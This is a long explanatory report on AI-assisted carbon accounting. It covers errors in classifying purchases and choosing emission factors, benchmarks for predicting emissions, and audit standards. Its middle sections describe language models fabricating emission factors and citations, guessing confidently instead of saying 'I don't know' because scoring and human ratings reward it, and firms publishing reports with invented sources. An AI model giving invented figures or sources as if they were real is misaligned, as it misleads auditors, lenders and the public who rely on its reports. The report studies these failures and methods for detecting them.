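The total is 1,100 tonnes (9%) lower than before, and a difference of 600 tonnes would have changed the lender's view. The table still looks orderly because spending adds up to £35m, every factor matches the database, and the multiplication is right. To find the mistake, somebody has to read the invoice or notice that steel spending is a fifth lower than expected. Checking only the lines with the largest estimated emissions could easily miss it, because the wrong code makes this line's emissions look small.

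The error in the total is the sum of sᵢ(aᵢ − cᵢ) over all lines, where sᵢ is the money spent on line i, aᵢ is the factor the model assigned and cᵢ is the factor for the correct category. An accuracy rate measures only the share of lines with the right category, so it doesn't reflect the money spent or the gap between the factors.

If the ledger has 1,000 lines, a model that wrongly codes 30 purchases of machinery parts, worth £1,000 each, as services is 97% accurate, and its total is 9 tonnes too low. Another model whose only mistake is on the £1m steel order is 99.9% accurate, but its total is 1,100 tonnes too low.

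Dumit and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. A simple statistical classifier chose the right category for 48.5% of the account names, against 40.6% for a language model given no examples. But the language model's factors were closer to the correct ones on average, with a root mean square error of 0.326 against 0.376. When the language model was wrong, it seems to have more often chosen an industry with similar emissions. The root mean square error still gives a £10 line the same weight as a £1m line, so it doesn't measure the error in tonnes. Weighting by money is not always possible with public data. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* reports that the amounts published with one of its collections were not good enough to calculate a weighted version of its limit on accuracy.

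An estimate can still be wrong when every line is sorted correctly. In the earlier example, every line was coded correctly, but the steel estimate was 1,500 tonnes too low. That error is larger than the one from the miscoded order, and it would not affect any classification score.

### Choosing an emission factor

Databases such as ecoinvent hold thousands of emission factors for specific materials and processes, and specialists can spend weeks matching a company's purchases to them. *Emission Factor Recommendation for Life Cycle Assessments with Generative AI* (Balaji, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Parakeet that automates the matching. Most of the researchers work at Amazon.

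Parakeet starts with the text of a purchase record, for example "FAC.WRC.OAL0508IN9.GRU" and a few words of Portuguese. A language model rewrites this as a plain English description of a combination wrench. A second model turns the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten emission factors whose descriptions are closest in meaning. The language model then picks one of the ten, here the factor for makers of saw blades and hand tools, and writes a justification. The result can be wrong if the rewriting misidentifies the product, if the right factor is not among the ten, or if the model chooses poorly from a good list. The database may also contain no suitable factor.

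The team tested Parakeet on six sets of data.

| Items | Type of factor | First choice accepted | Accepted choice in the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Austin purchases | Per dollar | 93.5% | 98.8% |
| Public sample of invoices | Per dollar | 97.1% | 100% |
| Office and warehouse products | Per dollar | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| Heavy equipment | Per dollar | 82.2% | 93.5% |
| Recipe ingredients | Physical unit | 71.0% | 72.9% |
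| Grocery packaging | Physical unit | 82.2% | 89.2% |

"Accepted" means that at least two of three human reviewers agreed with the choice. The reviewers saw Parakeet's plain-English description, its recommendation and its shortlist, but did not search the full database. They could reject every option, but the researchers acknowledge that showing people only the shortlist introduces bias. This bias may also partly explain why the reviewers agreed with one another about 95–97% of the time on the two sets where the team reports agreement. By contrast, a team member who was new to the field matched 55 items without Parakeet and later disagreed with 40% of the earlier choices he rechecked.

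The recipe ingredients show most clearly how a wrong factor gets into an estimate. To count as a match, a factor had to cover everything done to the product, and the reviewers found a valid factor for only 354 of the 1,956 ingredients. Parakeet chose the accepted factor for 98.1% of those. But in about 93% of its 567 errors, it supplied a factor when the right answer was "no match". For example, it gave wine the factor for grapes, which omits the emissions from winemaking. By these counts, Parakeet supplied a factor for about a third of the ingredients that had no valid one. Its overall accuracy was 71%, lower than the 82% that a useless program would have scored by always answering "no match".

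The grape factor is a real database entry, so a reviewer who only checks that it exists will find nothing wrong. The size of the error depends on the emissions from winemaking. Some wrong choices cause only small errors. In one of the team's examples, choosing "lentil production" instead of "market for lentil" gives 0.71 kg of CO2e per kilogram instead of 0.77, an error of 7.8%.

*Emission-GPT* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes more precautions against unsuitable factors. The system, demonstrated on vehicle exhaust, first asks the user for details such as the fuel and the region. It searches official guidelines before research papers, and it grades factors from the papers from A to D on four criteria: how representative the data are (35%), how reliable the method is (35%), the sample (20%) and the authority of the source (10%). When answering a question, the language model is instructed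 to say so if the system finds nothing relevant. The grades are useful for comparing sources, but a grade A factor for diesel lorries is still wrong for a lorry that runs on gas.

### Predicting a company's missing footprint

Banks and investors often need emissions figures for companies that have published none. The usual approach is to use data from companies that have reported their emissions to train a model that predicts emissions from facts such as sector, country and revenue. The model then estimates emissions for the company that has published none.

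Many companies' Scope 3 figures are spend-based or leave out categories, so a model trained to match them learns their errors too. Nguyen and colleagues studied this problem in *PLOS Climate* in 2023 by testing machine-learning predictions on Scope 3 datasets from different commercial providers. *GHGbench* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the large differences between the providers' figures. When two providers give different figures for a company, a model cannot match both, and its score depends partly on which provider's figures the tester used.

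Duan and colleagues built a newer, open test from the disclosures of about 12,000 companies between 2018 and 2023. For Scope 3, the best model had an R² of 0.688. R² is the share of the variation in emissions between companies that a model accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. They calculated it on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate ten times too high counts the same for a small firm as for a large one.

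An R² of 0.688 allows large errors. Suppose the standard deviation of companies' emissions is 1 on this scale, or a factor of ten. The standard deviation of the model's errors is then √(1 − 0.688), or about 0.56, which is a factor of 3.6. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of the predictions differ from the reported figures by more than a factor of 3.6. How far the predictions are from actual emissions is unknown.

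Most of the model's success comes from data on company size. With only country, sector, year and an average sector factor, the best Scope 3 score for companies with matched financial data was 0.139. Adding revenue, staff numbers, market value and earnings raised it to 0.653, and dividing sectors more finely raised it to 0.688. These are sensible predictors, but none of them shows whether a company buys its steel from a low-emission or high-emission mill. So two companies of the same size in the same business will get similar predictions even if one has spent ten years cleaning up its supply chain.

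The predictions are also less accurate for regions outside the training data. When the team trained models on two of three regions (the United States, the European Union and Asia-Pacific) and tested them on the third, the scores of the leading tree-based models fell from about 0.64 to between 0.45 and 0.49. A simple linear model did best, at 0.51. Part of the fall may occur because randomly splitting the data can put one year of a company's reports in the training set and another in the test set. General-purpose language models did worse than the specialised ones, by 0.32 to 1.12 on a sample of 200 records.

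Simply extending the trend in a company's own past reports worked much better than any of this, with an R² of about 0.94–0.96 in the team's forecasting test, but this is only possible for companies that have reported before. The result is good evidence that reported figures are stable from year to year across this large sample, though some of that stability probably comes from companies repeating the same method.

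### Writing the figure or the inventory directly

Someone can also ask a chatbot directly for the emissions from a tonne of steel. It will usually give a number, but if it doesn't cite a source, the reader cannot tell where the number came from. Most research systems therefore give the model documents to work from.

*Carbon Footprint Accounting Driven by Large Language Models and Retrieval-augmented Generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a system that uses GPT-4 to estimate carbon footprints in five industries. The system splits technical documents into short passages, finds those closest to a question such as how much electricity aluminium smelting uses, and gives them to GPT-4. GPT-4 returns a value, and ordinary software combines the values into a footprint. The system can go wrong by finding the wrong passage, misreading a number or confusing units. Individual values from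 other language models in the comparison were off by as much as 171,000%, probably because of confused units in at least some cases.

For lithium batteries, individual values from the team's own system were off by up to 1,466%, but the final footprint was within 0.07% of the expected one. Perhaps the worst errors affected inputs that hardly matter, or perhaps large errors cancelled out. For aluminium, individual values were off by at most 53%, but the total was off by 2–19%. A nearly perfect total is therefore poor evidence that the values behind it are right. Experts had also taken the "true" values from the same literature, so the test measured how well the system reads documents, and a system that faithfully copied a document's error was marked correct.

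Some systems combine several of these uses, which makes it harder to trace a number to its source. *The Carbon Footprint Wizard* (Aslan, Heijungs and Ilievski, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates the footprint of a recipe. A language model lists the ingredients and converts the quantities to grams, so it has to estimate how much "a handful of spinach" weighs. The system offers up to three matches from each of three databases, and the user chooses among them. If a database has no figure for the user's country, the system averages the figures for other countries. If no match is suitable, the ingredient gets no result. The language model then estimates the emissions from cooking and adds everything up. The total combines published factors with the model's own estimates of weights and energy.

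*SpiderGen* (Sitaraman, Balaji and Agarwal, 2026) automates an earlier step, deciding which processes an assessment should include. Given a product category, the system has a language model list sample products and the steps for making, using and disposing of each one. It groups similar steps, has the model describe each group, and puts the results in order. The output is a map of processes without emissions, so someone still has to supply quantities and emission factors. Any process missing from the map will be left out of the footprint.

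The team collected 65 official documents listing the processes for a product category, and scored ten of the generated maps by hand. The average F1 score was 65%, against 53% for a language model given only one example. Woven fabric scored 84% and railways 40%. On average, 81% of the processes in the generated maps were appropriate, which together with the F1 score suggests that the system found only a little over half of the official ones. It tended to miss supporting processes and to add steps such as quality control where they did not belong. The researchers note that experts may disagree with the official lists, and that how to test such a system where no list exists remains unsolved.

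### Faster estimates from the same data

The strong case for using AI here rests mostly on speed and coverage. For per-dollar emission factors, Parakeet takes about 11 seconds and costs just over one cent per item. It can assign 8,000 factors a day by itself, or 2,000 with six people checking its choices. The newcomer who worked without it needed about four hours for his 55 items. SpiderGen produces a process map in under ten minutes for less than a dollar, whereas Sitaraman and colleagues cite a cost of over $25,000 and up to 21 person-days for the traditional route. At those prices, small suppliers that could never afford a product assessment might be able to get a rough one.

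Models also treat purchases more uniformly than a changing group of staff would. Dumit and colleagues point out that two companies with identical spending can report considerably different footprints if they classify it differently. But uniform treatment repeats mistakes. If the £1m steel order arrives as twelve monthly invoices with the same wording, a clerk may miscode two of them, while a model that miscodes one will probably miscode all twelve. If the company then switches to a better model next year, its accounts will show an extra 1,100 tonnes even though nothing has changed at the steelworks.

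AI cannot supply missing primary data, meaning data from the suppliers themselves, and better models won't change that. The language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with cryptic descriptions. But a ledger line that reads "steel, £1m" contains no information about what fuel the furnace burned. Jain and colleagues defend the use of financial records, arguing that large companies have tried hard to collect supplier data and made no notable progress.

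The complaint is a weak argument for sorting purchases by hand, since a person would have the same ledger and factors. A fairer worry is that a cheap, complete-looking inventory makes companies less inclined to ask suppliers for anything better. Balaji and colleagues recommend human review for items that have large emissions or affect important decisions, and Donaldson and colleagues likewise describe pairing a model's recommendations with expert judgement as a pragmatic division of labour. The example company would do best to use the time saved on £20m of services to get fuel and electricity records from its steel suppliers.

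## How do fabricated figures arise, and how can they be found?

Suppose the example company asks a chatbot for an emission factor for steel. The chatbot answers 1.2 kg of CO2e per pound and cites a government table. If the table has no entry for steel, the 1.2 is a fabricated figure, meaning a number that a model generated without the source or calculation it appears to rest on. It may still be close to the truth. A factor of 0.8 copied correctly from a real but outdated table may be a worse estimate, but it isn't fabricated. A reviewer can find the table, see how old it is and decide how much to rely on it.

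Researchers call invented output "hallucination", but their definitions differ on whether it has to be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) mostly mean plausible falsehoods, so a guess that happened to be correct would not count. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) also include content that a model fabricates without a reliable basis. The broader definition is more useful for emission factors, because a reviewer can check whether a table contains 1.2 but not whether 1.2 is the true value.

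### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn to spell this way because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

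Their proof relates producing correct statements to recognising them. Suppose a model classifies a set of statements, half valid and half errors, and misjudges a share m of them. Its error rate when generating statements is then at least 2m − v/e − δ, where v/e is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so v/e is tiny, and ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. If the model classifies dates no better than chance, m is close to a half and nearly all the dates it produces will be wrong.

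A model can easily learn from its training text that steel causes more emissions per pound spent than consultancy. But the exact factor for one grade of steel in one edition of one database, like a person's birthday, can't be inferred from a pattern. That number may appear online once or not at all, especially if the database requires a licence. So a model can produce a number of about the right size without having any record of the entry it cites.

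After pretraining, developers train models further and compare them on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar incentive in training on human preferences. People who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so this training can reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance.

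Telling a model not to guess doesn't always stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A proof supports the account of pretraining, but it applies only to models before any further training. The account of test scores is an argument from incentives, and nobody in the study trained a model under different marking to see whether it invented less. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a system could avoid it entirely by answering from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". This design is quite practical for emission factors, since the published factors are already in databases, but the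 company would have to accept some blank lines in its inventory.

### Why an invented factor looks plausible

A reviewer who scans a list of factors for odd values will catch a steel factor of 1,200 kg per pound, which is probably a unit error. This check is weak against fabrication because the model learned from text containing real factors, so the ones it makes up tend to be in the same range.

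Real factors also vary so much that any sensible range has to be wide. Even EXIOBASE's suspect factor for Korean office machinery, 5.9 kg per euro, was a genuine database entry. An invented factor of 0.7 for the same machinery would attract no attention.

Suppose 2% of the lines in an inventory contain fabricated factors, and the reviewer's range includes 95% of the genuine factors and 90% of the fabricated ones. Among the lines that pass, 1.9% still contain fabricated factors. Among the lines that fail, only about 4% do, so the reviewer would spend most of the follow-up time on genuine factors.

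In *Eco-Amazon*, Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues (2026) had two language models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write lifetime carbon footprints for 49,902 products sold on Amazon. They told the models to look first for an official report from the manufacturer, and to label each answer "manufacturer report" or "estimation". But the models worked from product listings, not from a collection of manufacturers' reports, and the paper describes no check of the labels. An answer labelled "manufacturer report" could therefore be a figure the model retained from training or one it made up.

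The team did compare the models' figures with manufacturers' declared footprints for 159 products. It calls the declared footprints ground truth, though they are estimates too. Some of the results, in kilograms of CO2e, were:

| Product | Manufacturer | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 Original jeans | 33.40 | 33.40 | 33.00 |
| Logitech wireless mouse | 3.97 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| ThinkPad P1 laptop | 312.00 | 347.50 | 639.25 |
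| Benchmark OVO table | 66.90 | 182.50 | 78.07 |
| Dell U2717D monitor | 541.00 | 232.50 | 239.32 |

Few readers would question any of the models' numbers without the manufacturers' figures. The two estimates for the monitor are within 7 kg of each other, but both are less than half the declared footprint. The estimate for the jeans matches the published figure to the second decimal, so that figure was probably in the model's training data. Spillo and colleagues argue that such memorised answers are not a problem, because the aim is to get the right value. That is reasonable for their purpose of recommending greener products, and the models did rank products much better than they estimated their footprints. However, an auditor can't tell the memorised 33.40 from the guessed 232.50 without the manufacturers' reports.

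### What experts found when they checked models' answers

The life cycle assessment test by Donaldson and colleagues gives some idea of how often models invent sources in this field. The researchers gave 11 general-purpose models 22 tasks, and 17 practitioners completed 168 reviews of the answers without seeing which model had written each one. The models had no documents or search tools, so they could answer only from their training.

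The reviewers judged that 37% of the answers contained something inaccurate or misleading. The rate ranged from 25% for three of the models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1, whose answers confused reviewers because the survey showed the model's reasoning and conclusion as one text. The 37% is not a fabrication rate, because one error was enough for a whole answer to count, and during a trial some reviewers marked accurate answers as misleading over their explanation or formatting. Elsewhere the paper reports that around one in five answers contained factual errors.

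To measure invention more directly, the team asked for citations on some of the tasks. Reviewers marked whether each cited document was real and relevant, real but irrelevant, non-existent or impossible to access. For some models, up to 40% of citations were invented. The paper's formula for this rate divides correct citations by the total, which would give a model with no invented citations a score of 100%. This is probably a notation error, since the paper treats such models as the best performers, but the 40% figure deserves some caution.

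Reviewers found no invented citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models. They had few citations to check, so the team concludes only that these models invent less than roughly 10% of their citations. The true rates may be higher, because a model that invents one citation in ten will still produce ten genuine ones in a row about 35% of the time.

Citations were a stand-in because experts can check them objectively. Nobody measured how many numbers the models invented. A model can cite a real document for a number that isn't in it, so the fabrication rate could be higher for figures than for citations.

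The models in the test date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones probably invent less, particularly when they can search, but it is hard to say by how much. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability in AI applications, finds that studies of hallucination use such different definitions, questions and subjects that no combined rate is defensible. Companies also don't always use the newest models, so improvements may take a while to reach the software that produces their emissions figures.

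### Invented sources in professional reports

Several large accountancy and consulting firms have published fabricated material. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered an assurance review to the Australian government on a computer system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. The review cost A$440,000, according to Newsday (2025). Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations lists two books that the review attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. Newsday also reports a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

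Deloitte explained in a letter, which the Department of Finance later released, that staff had finished the review and then used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The tool therefore introduced the fabrications during a clerical step, even though staff had given it the full list of sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte's in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were not the best models available by then.

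The employment department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The correspondence contains no mention of invented figures.

*Chasing the Hallucinations* describes how GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for finding invented citations, checked by hand the sources in an EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes. The report's executive summary valued the world's loyalty points at $200bn and stated that 30–50% of them go unused. About six pages later, the report gave $200bn as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400bn. It cited a Forbes article for the first claim and a McKinsey study for the second, and GPTZero found that neither source existed.

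The $200bn figure was probably not a new invention. GPTZero found the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy" in a real Forbes article from 2020. It also found the non-existent McKinsey study in a financial technology blog published six months before EY's report, next to a similar claim about idle points. But the report had no evidence for the number. According to *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*, published by ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, more than 70% of the report's 27 citations were made up or wrong, and EY Canada withdrew it.

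Similar cases continued through 2026. KPMG withdrew a report on AI after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations denied its claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In July, The Irish Times ran *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* that the company was accused of including as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

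None of these reports was a carbon inventory, and nobody knows how many sound reports the same firms published. The cases probably also overstate how much of the problem involves references, because false references are easier to catch. Anyone can search for a book title in a minute, and UBS can recognize a false claim about its own business, but an outsider has no quick way to test a number that comes without a source.

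### Checking a figure against its source

The most direct test is to open the cited source and look for the value. For the steel factor, the reviewer needs to find 1.2 kilograms per pound in the table's row for steel products. If the table doesn't exist or doesn't contain the number, the reviewer has found a fabrication or a wrong reference, and in either case the figure is unsupported until someone finds a source for it. The check is much quicker if the company has recorded the edition and row.

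Software can do much of this. When factors are supposed to come from a database, a short program can compare every one with its entry, so no sampling is needed. Documents are harder, but *Scope3Trace* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts emissions figures from companies' sustainability reports and ties each value to a passage. A language model finds the relevant pages and rebuilds the tables. Ordinary code then reads the numbers and checks that each one appears in the source.

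The team tested the system on 200 human-annotated reports. Its exact-match score was 0.96, which fell to 0.78 without the step that ties values to passages. GPT-4o scored 0.72 when it was given the whole document and asked to return the figures. The difference is good evidence that automatic checking against the source is worthwhile, although not every mismatch was an invention, since a model can also read the wrong column. The check has to cover the label as well as the number, because the report will also contain similar figures, such as last year's total or the Scope 1 figure.

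Zheng and colleagues also found that letting several AI agents discuss the figures freely made the results worse, with exact-match scores of 0.48–0.59. The agents repeatedly overwrote correct values. This finding and Deloitte's formatting mishap are good reasons to check the final version of an inventory, after the last step in which a model could have changed it.

Finding the number in a source isn't always enough. A reviewer who traced EY's $200bn to the blog would have found a real page making roughly the right claim, but no evidence for it. The reviewer has to trace the figure back to whoever measured or calculated it. This may get harder, because an invented figure can later reappear with a genuine web page as its source. GPTZero found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all drew on EY's flawed report when asked about loyalty fraud.

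When a model presents a figure as the result of a calculation instead of citing a document, a reviewer can test it by repeating the calculation. If the model reports 6,240 tonnes for steel, "based on £5m at 1.2 kg per pound", the multiplication gives 6,000 tonnes, leaving 240 unexplained. Recomputing catches invented results but not invented inputs, because £5m at a fabricated 1.2 kg per pound still gives 6,000 tonnes.

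### Testing whether a model admits a gap

A reviewer can also test the system that produced the figures by adding a few products that don't exist to the purchase records, such as a steel grade that no mill makes. If the system returns a factor and a citation for the imaginary grade, it will probably do the same for real products missing from the database. The general steel factor, labeled as a substitute, would be an acceptable result.

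Strange names may be easier to reject than ordinary ones, so a better decoy is a common product whose entry has been removed from a copy of the database. Real gaps work too, such as the recipe ingredients that had no valid factor in the Parakeet test.

A system that passes such a test by correctly reporting a gap for all of 20 decoys could still be inventing factors for up to 14% of similar products, at 95% confidence. The result also describes only the system's general behavior, so it can't show that any particular line in the inventory is genuine.

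Another test uses a marking scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues. The model is told to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one gains one and "I don't know" scores zero. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns an average of p − 9(1 − p) points, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. Because no true value is available, "right" has to mean that the cited source contains the figure.

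The reviewer runs the same purchases twice, once with this instruction and once with a request for a best guess. The first lines to check are those where the model gives a number only in the second run. If the model answers every line both times, either it has good support for all of them or the instruction isn't working, and some decoys would help to tell which. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* gives some reason to expect the method to work, since it cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The birthday example shows that the method can also fail completely.

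### How many lines to check

When people have to read the sources, they can usually check only a sample. If a share p of the lines is fabricated and the reviewer checks n lines at random, the chance of missing every fabrication is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 2% fabricated, a reviewer who checks 60 lines will miss them all 30% of the time. The reviewer needs to check 149 lines to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

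| Share of lines fabricated | Chance that 60 checks find none | Lines needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 598 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 2% | 30% | 149 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |

The last column is roughly three divided by the share. The figures assume a very large ledger. In one with 1,000 lines, 20 of them fabricated, 138 checks are enough instead of 149. The figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every fabrication in the sample. If the reviewer misses one in five, for example because the number happens to appear elsewhere in the cited document, the 149 checks rise to 186.

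Checking a small random sample works well when errors are common. At least 19 of EY's 27 citations were faulty, so anyone who had looked up three at random would have had a 98% chance of finding a bad one. Rare fabrications are easy to miss, and even a clean sample of 60 lines is compatible with almost 5% of all the lines being invented. Finding one fabrication doesn't reveal how many others there are, so the sensible response is to find out which step produced it and check everything else that came through that step.

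Sampling lines at random gives large orders no more chance of being checked than small ones. If the only fabricated factor is on the £1m steel order, a random sample of 60 from 1,000 lines has a 6% chance of including it. Drawing 60 pounds at random from the £35m of spending, and checking the lines they belong to, raises the chance to 82%. Selecting lines by estimated emissions could miss the order if the invented factor is too low, as it could when the order was coded as services.

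### Why digit tests are weak

Auditors sometimes look for invented amounts in a ledger by counting first digits. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Benford's law gives the share beginning with digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). People who make up amounts tend to use first digits more evenly, so counting them can help auditors spot the invented amounts.

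Benford's law is a poor test for emission factors. A company may use only a few dozen different factors, many of them within a narrow range, so there is no reason to expect genuine ones to follow the law. Testing the estimated tonnes instead doesn't help. Multiplying amounts by a constant doesn't change whether they follow Benford's law, so if the spending in each category follows it, the tonnes will too, even if a model invented every factor.

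The test also detects fabrication only when there is a lot of it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 estimates are invented and, improbably, all 20 begin with 5. The expected number of estimates beginning with 5 rises from 79 to 98, an increase that the standard statistical test would usually miss.

Last digits can be more revealing, but they may only reflect how someone processed the numbers. Most of o3-mini's larger figures in the Eco-Amazon comparison end in .00, .25, .50 or .75, probably because the team ran each estimate four times and averaged whole-number answers. Its figure for an Apple TV is 46.75 kg, and the declared figure is 46 kg. If 46.75 is an average of four whole numbers, the answers varied between runs, which would be odd if the model had been copying the manufacturer's report.

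## How do auditors test an estimate they cannot verify?

An auditor can check whether the example company followed an accepted method, used real data and told readers how uncertain the result is, but cannot find out what the company's £5m of steel really emitted. The main international rules for this work are in ISSA 5000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on sustainability information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) is one national edition.

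The standard applies to information for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, although practitioners may use it earlier. For a company that reports by calendar year, it first becomes mandatory for 2027, and ACCA therefore cautions that practical experience with it is limited. The standard covers companies of every size and any suitable set of reporting rules. Practitioners need not be accountants if they meet its ethics and quality requirements.

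According to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), ISSA 5000 does not override local rules, but a practitioner who follows local rules that conflict with the standard does not automatically comply with it.

In the European Union, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires limited assurance from the companies it covers. The directive originally included a later move to reasonable assurance, but EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to drop it and to exempt many smaller companies. California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, covers companies with revenue above $1bn that do business in the state. It requires limited assurance for Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. Scope 3 reporting starts in 2027, with limited assurance from 2030. So neither law requires more than limited assurance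 for a Scope 3 estimate like the example company's.

### What the two levels require

ISSA 5000 sets out the practitioner's duties for estimates in parallel columns, one for each level of assurance. The table simplifies these duties and adds the related rules on comparing a figure with what the practitioner would expect.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the practitioner looks for risk | Each disclosure as a whole | Each disclosure, by type of possible error |
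| Reporting rules for estimates | Evaluate whether the company applied them properly | The same |
| Method | Evaluate whether it is appropriate and consistently applied, and whether any changes are justified | Test it, along with the assumptions and data, or use one of the other two approaches |
| Practitioner's own estimate | Optional | One of the three approaches |
| Evidence from later events | Optional as a test of the estimate | One of the three approaches |
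| Expected figure for comparison | May cover only the direction of a trend | Precise enough to reveal a material error |
| Response to an odd result | Ask management, then consider whether to do more | Ask management, get evidence for the answer and do more if necessary |

"Type of possible error" refers to what auditors call assertions. A company that reports 12,000 tonnes implicitly asserts, among other things, that the figure includes every purchase, that the purchases belong to this year, and that someone calculated it correctly. The practitioner considers how each of these assertions could be false at the reasonable level, but at the limited level may simply consider how the figure as a whole could be wrong.

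The gap is wide for assumptions and data. In the IAASB's sample wording for a limited assurance report, the practitioner discloses that the procedures "did not include testing the data on which the estimates are based". The practitioner did not develop a separate estimate either. At the example company, such a practitioner would ask how the company estimated emissions from steel, judge whether a spend-based method was acceptable, and check that the company used the same method last year. The practitioner could do all of this without opening the table that the factor of 1.2 was supposed to come from, and so could miss that a chatbot had invented it.

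The practitioner can check the emission factors against the table. ISSA 5000 includes agreeing emission factors to sources such as government publications among its examples of detailed tests, and a practitioner may borrow procedures from the reasonable assurance column. For a ledger with only a few dozen distinct factors, the check might take an afternoon, so it is hard to justify leaving it out.

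The miscoded steel order shows how the levels of assurance differ once something looks wrong. When the model coded £1m of steel as services, recorded steel spending fell from £5m to £4m. Each pound moved from steel to services removes 1.1 kg from the estimate, so miscoding about £545,000 of steel produces a material error of 600 tonnes. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance would therefore need to predict steel spending to within about 11%, which is feasible if production figures are available. A practitioner giving limited assurance might expect only roughly flat spending, but would probably still notice a fall of a fifth.

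Management might then explain that the company used up old stock and bought less steel. At the reasonable level, the practitioner has to get evidence for that, such as stock records. At the limited level, the practitioner considers the answer and decides whether more work is needed. But if the practitioner has come to believe that the figure may be materially wrong, they must keep investigating, even if management's answer is plausible, until it is clear either that a material error is unlikely or that there is one.

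### Three approaches borrowed from financial audits

Financial auditors have long tested estimates such as how much of a customer's debt a company will recover. ISA 540, the international standard for auditing estimates, gives them three approaches: look at later events, test how management made the estimate, or develop their own figure or range. ISSA 5000, the international standard for sustainability assurance, requires at least one of the same three for reasonable assurance. These approaches work less well for emissions because they were designed for estimates whose outcome often becomes known.

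| Approach | A customer's £1m debt | Emissions from £5m of steel |
|---|---|---|
| Later events | The customer pays £650,000 in February | Refunds may correct the spending, but the emissions stay unknown |
| Testing management's method | Check the customer's accounts and payment history | Check the invoices, categories, factor and calculation |
| Auditor's own figure or range | Estimate recovery from similar debts | Estimate emissions from tonnes of steel |

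Auditors can test some estimates against later events. If the customer pays £650,000 in February, the auditor has good evidence about whether December's estimate of £700,000 was reasonable. There is no such payment to check the steel estimate against. A mill may refund £500,000 for a faulty batch after the year end, which would reduce the spending to £4.5m and the estimate to 5,400 tonnes, but this would correct only the input.

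ISSA 5000 also gives revised emission factors as an example of a later event. Suppose the publisher raises the steel factor from 1.2 to 1.3 in February, before the practitioner signs. If the company adopts the new factor, its estimate rises by 500 tonnes. Whether it should depends on the reporting rules and on why the factor changed. A correction to data for the reporting year is relevant, but a factor based on the following year's prices may not be. Either way, the new figure would still be an estimate, and it could be further from the true value than the old one.

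**Testing management's method** remains largely possible and is likely to make up most of the work on a Scope 3 estimate. The practitioner evaluates the method, assumptions and data. They can trace amounts to invoices and ask why the company didn't use the weight of the steel, and they can also check a sample of the categories that the AI system assigned.

The standard focuses on significant assumptions, those where a reasonable variation would materially change the result. In the example, a 10% error in the steel factor would change the total by 600 tonnes, as would a 15% error in the machinery factor or a 30% error in the services factor. All three are significant given the 80% uncertainty that De Paepe and colleagues assign to such factors. The practitioner may also ask which alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them. If the company tried three factors for steel and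 kept the lowest, it should have a reason other than the lower total.

The practitioner can develop their own figure or range, using a different model or the company's model with different assumptions. For steel, the practitioner could write to the suppliers to confirm the quantities and types of material delivered, which the IAASB gives as an example of a procedure. Suppose the suppliers confirm 5,000 tonnes, and published factors for similar steel run from an illustrative 1.3 to 1.7 tonnes of CO2e per tonne. The practitioner's range is then 6,500 to 8,500 tonnes of CO2e.

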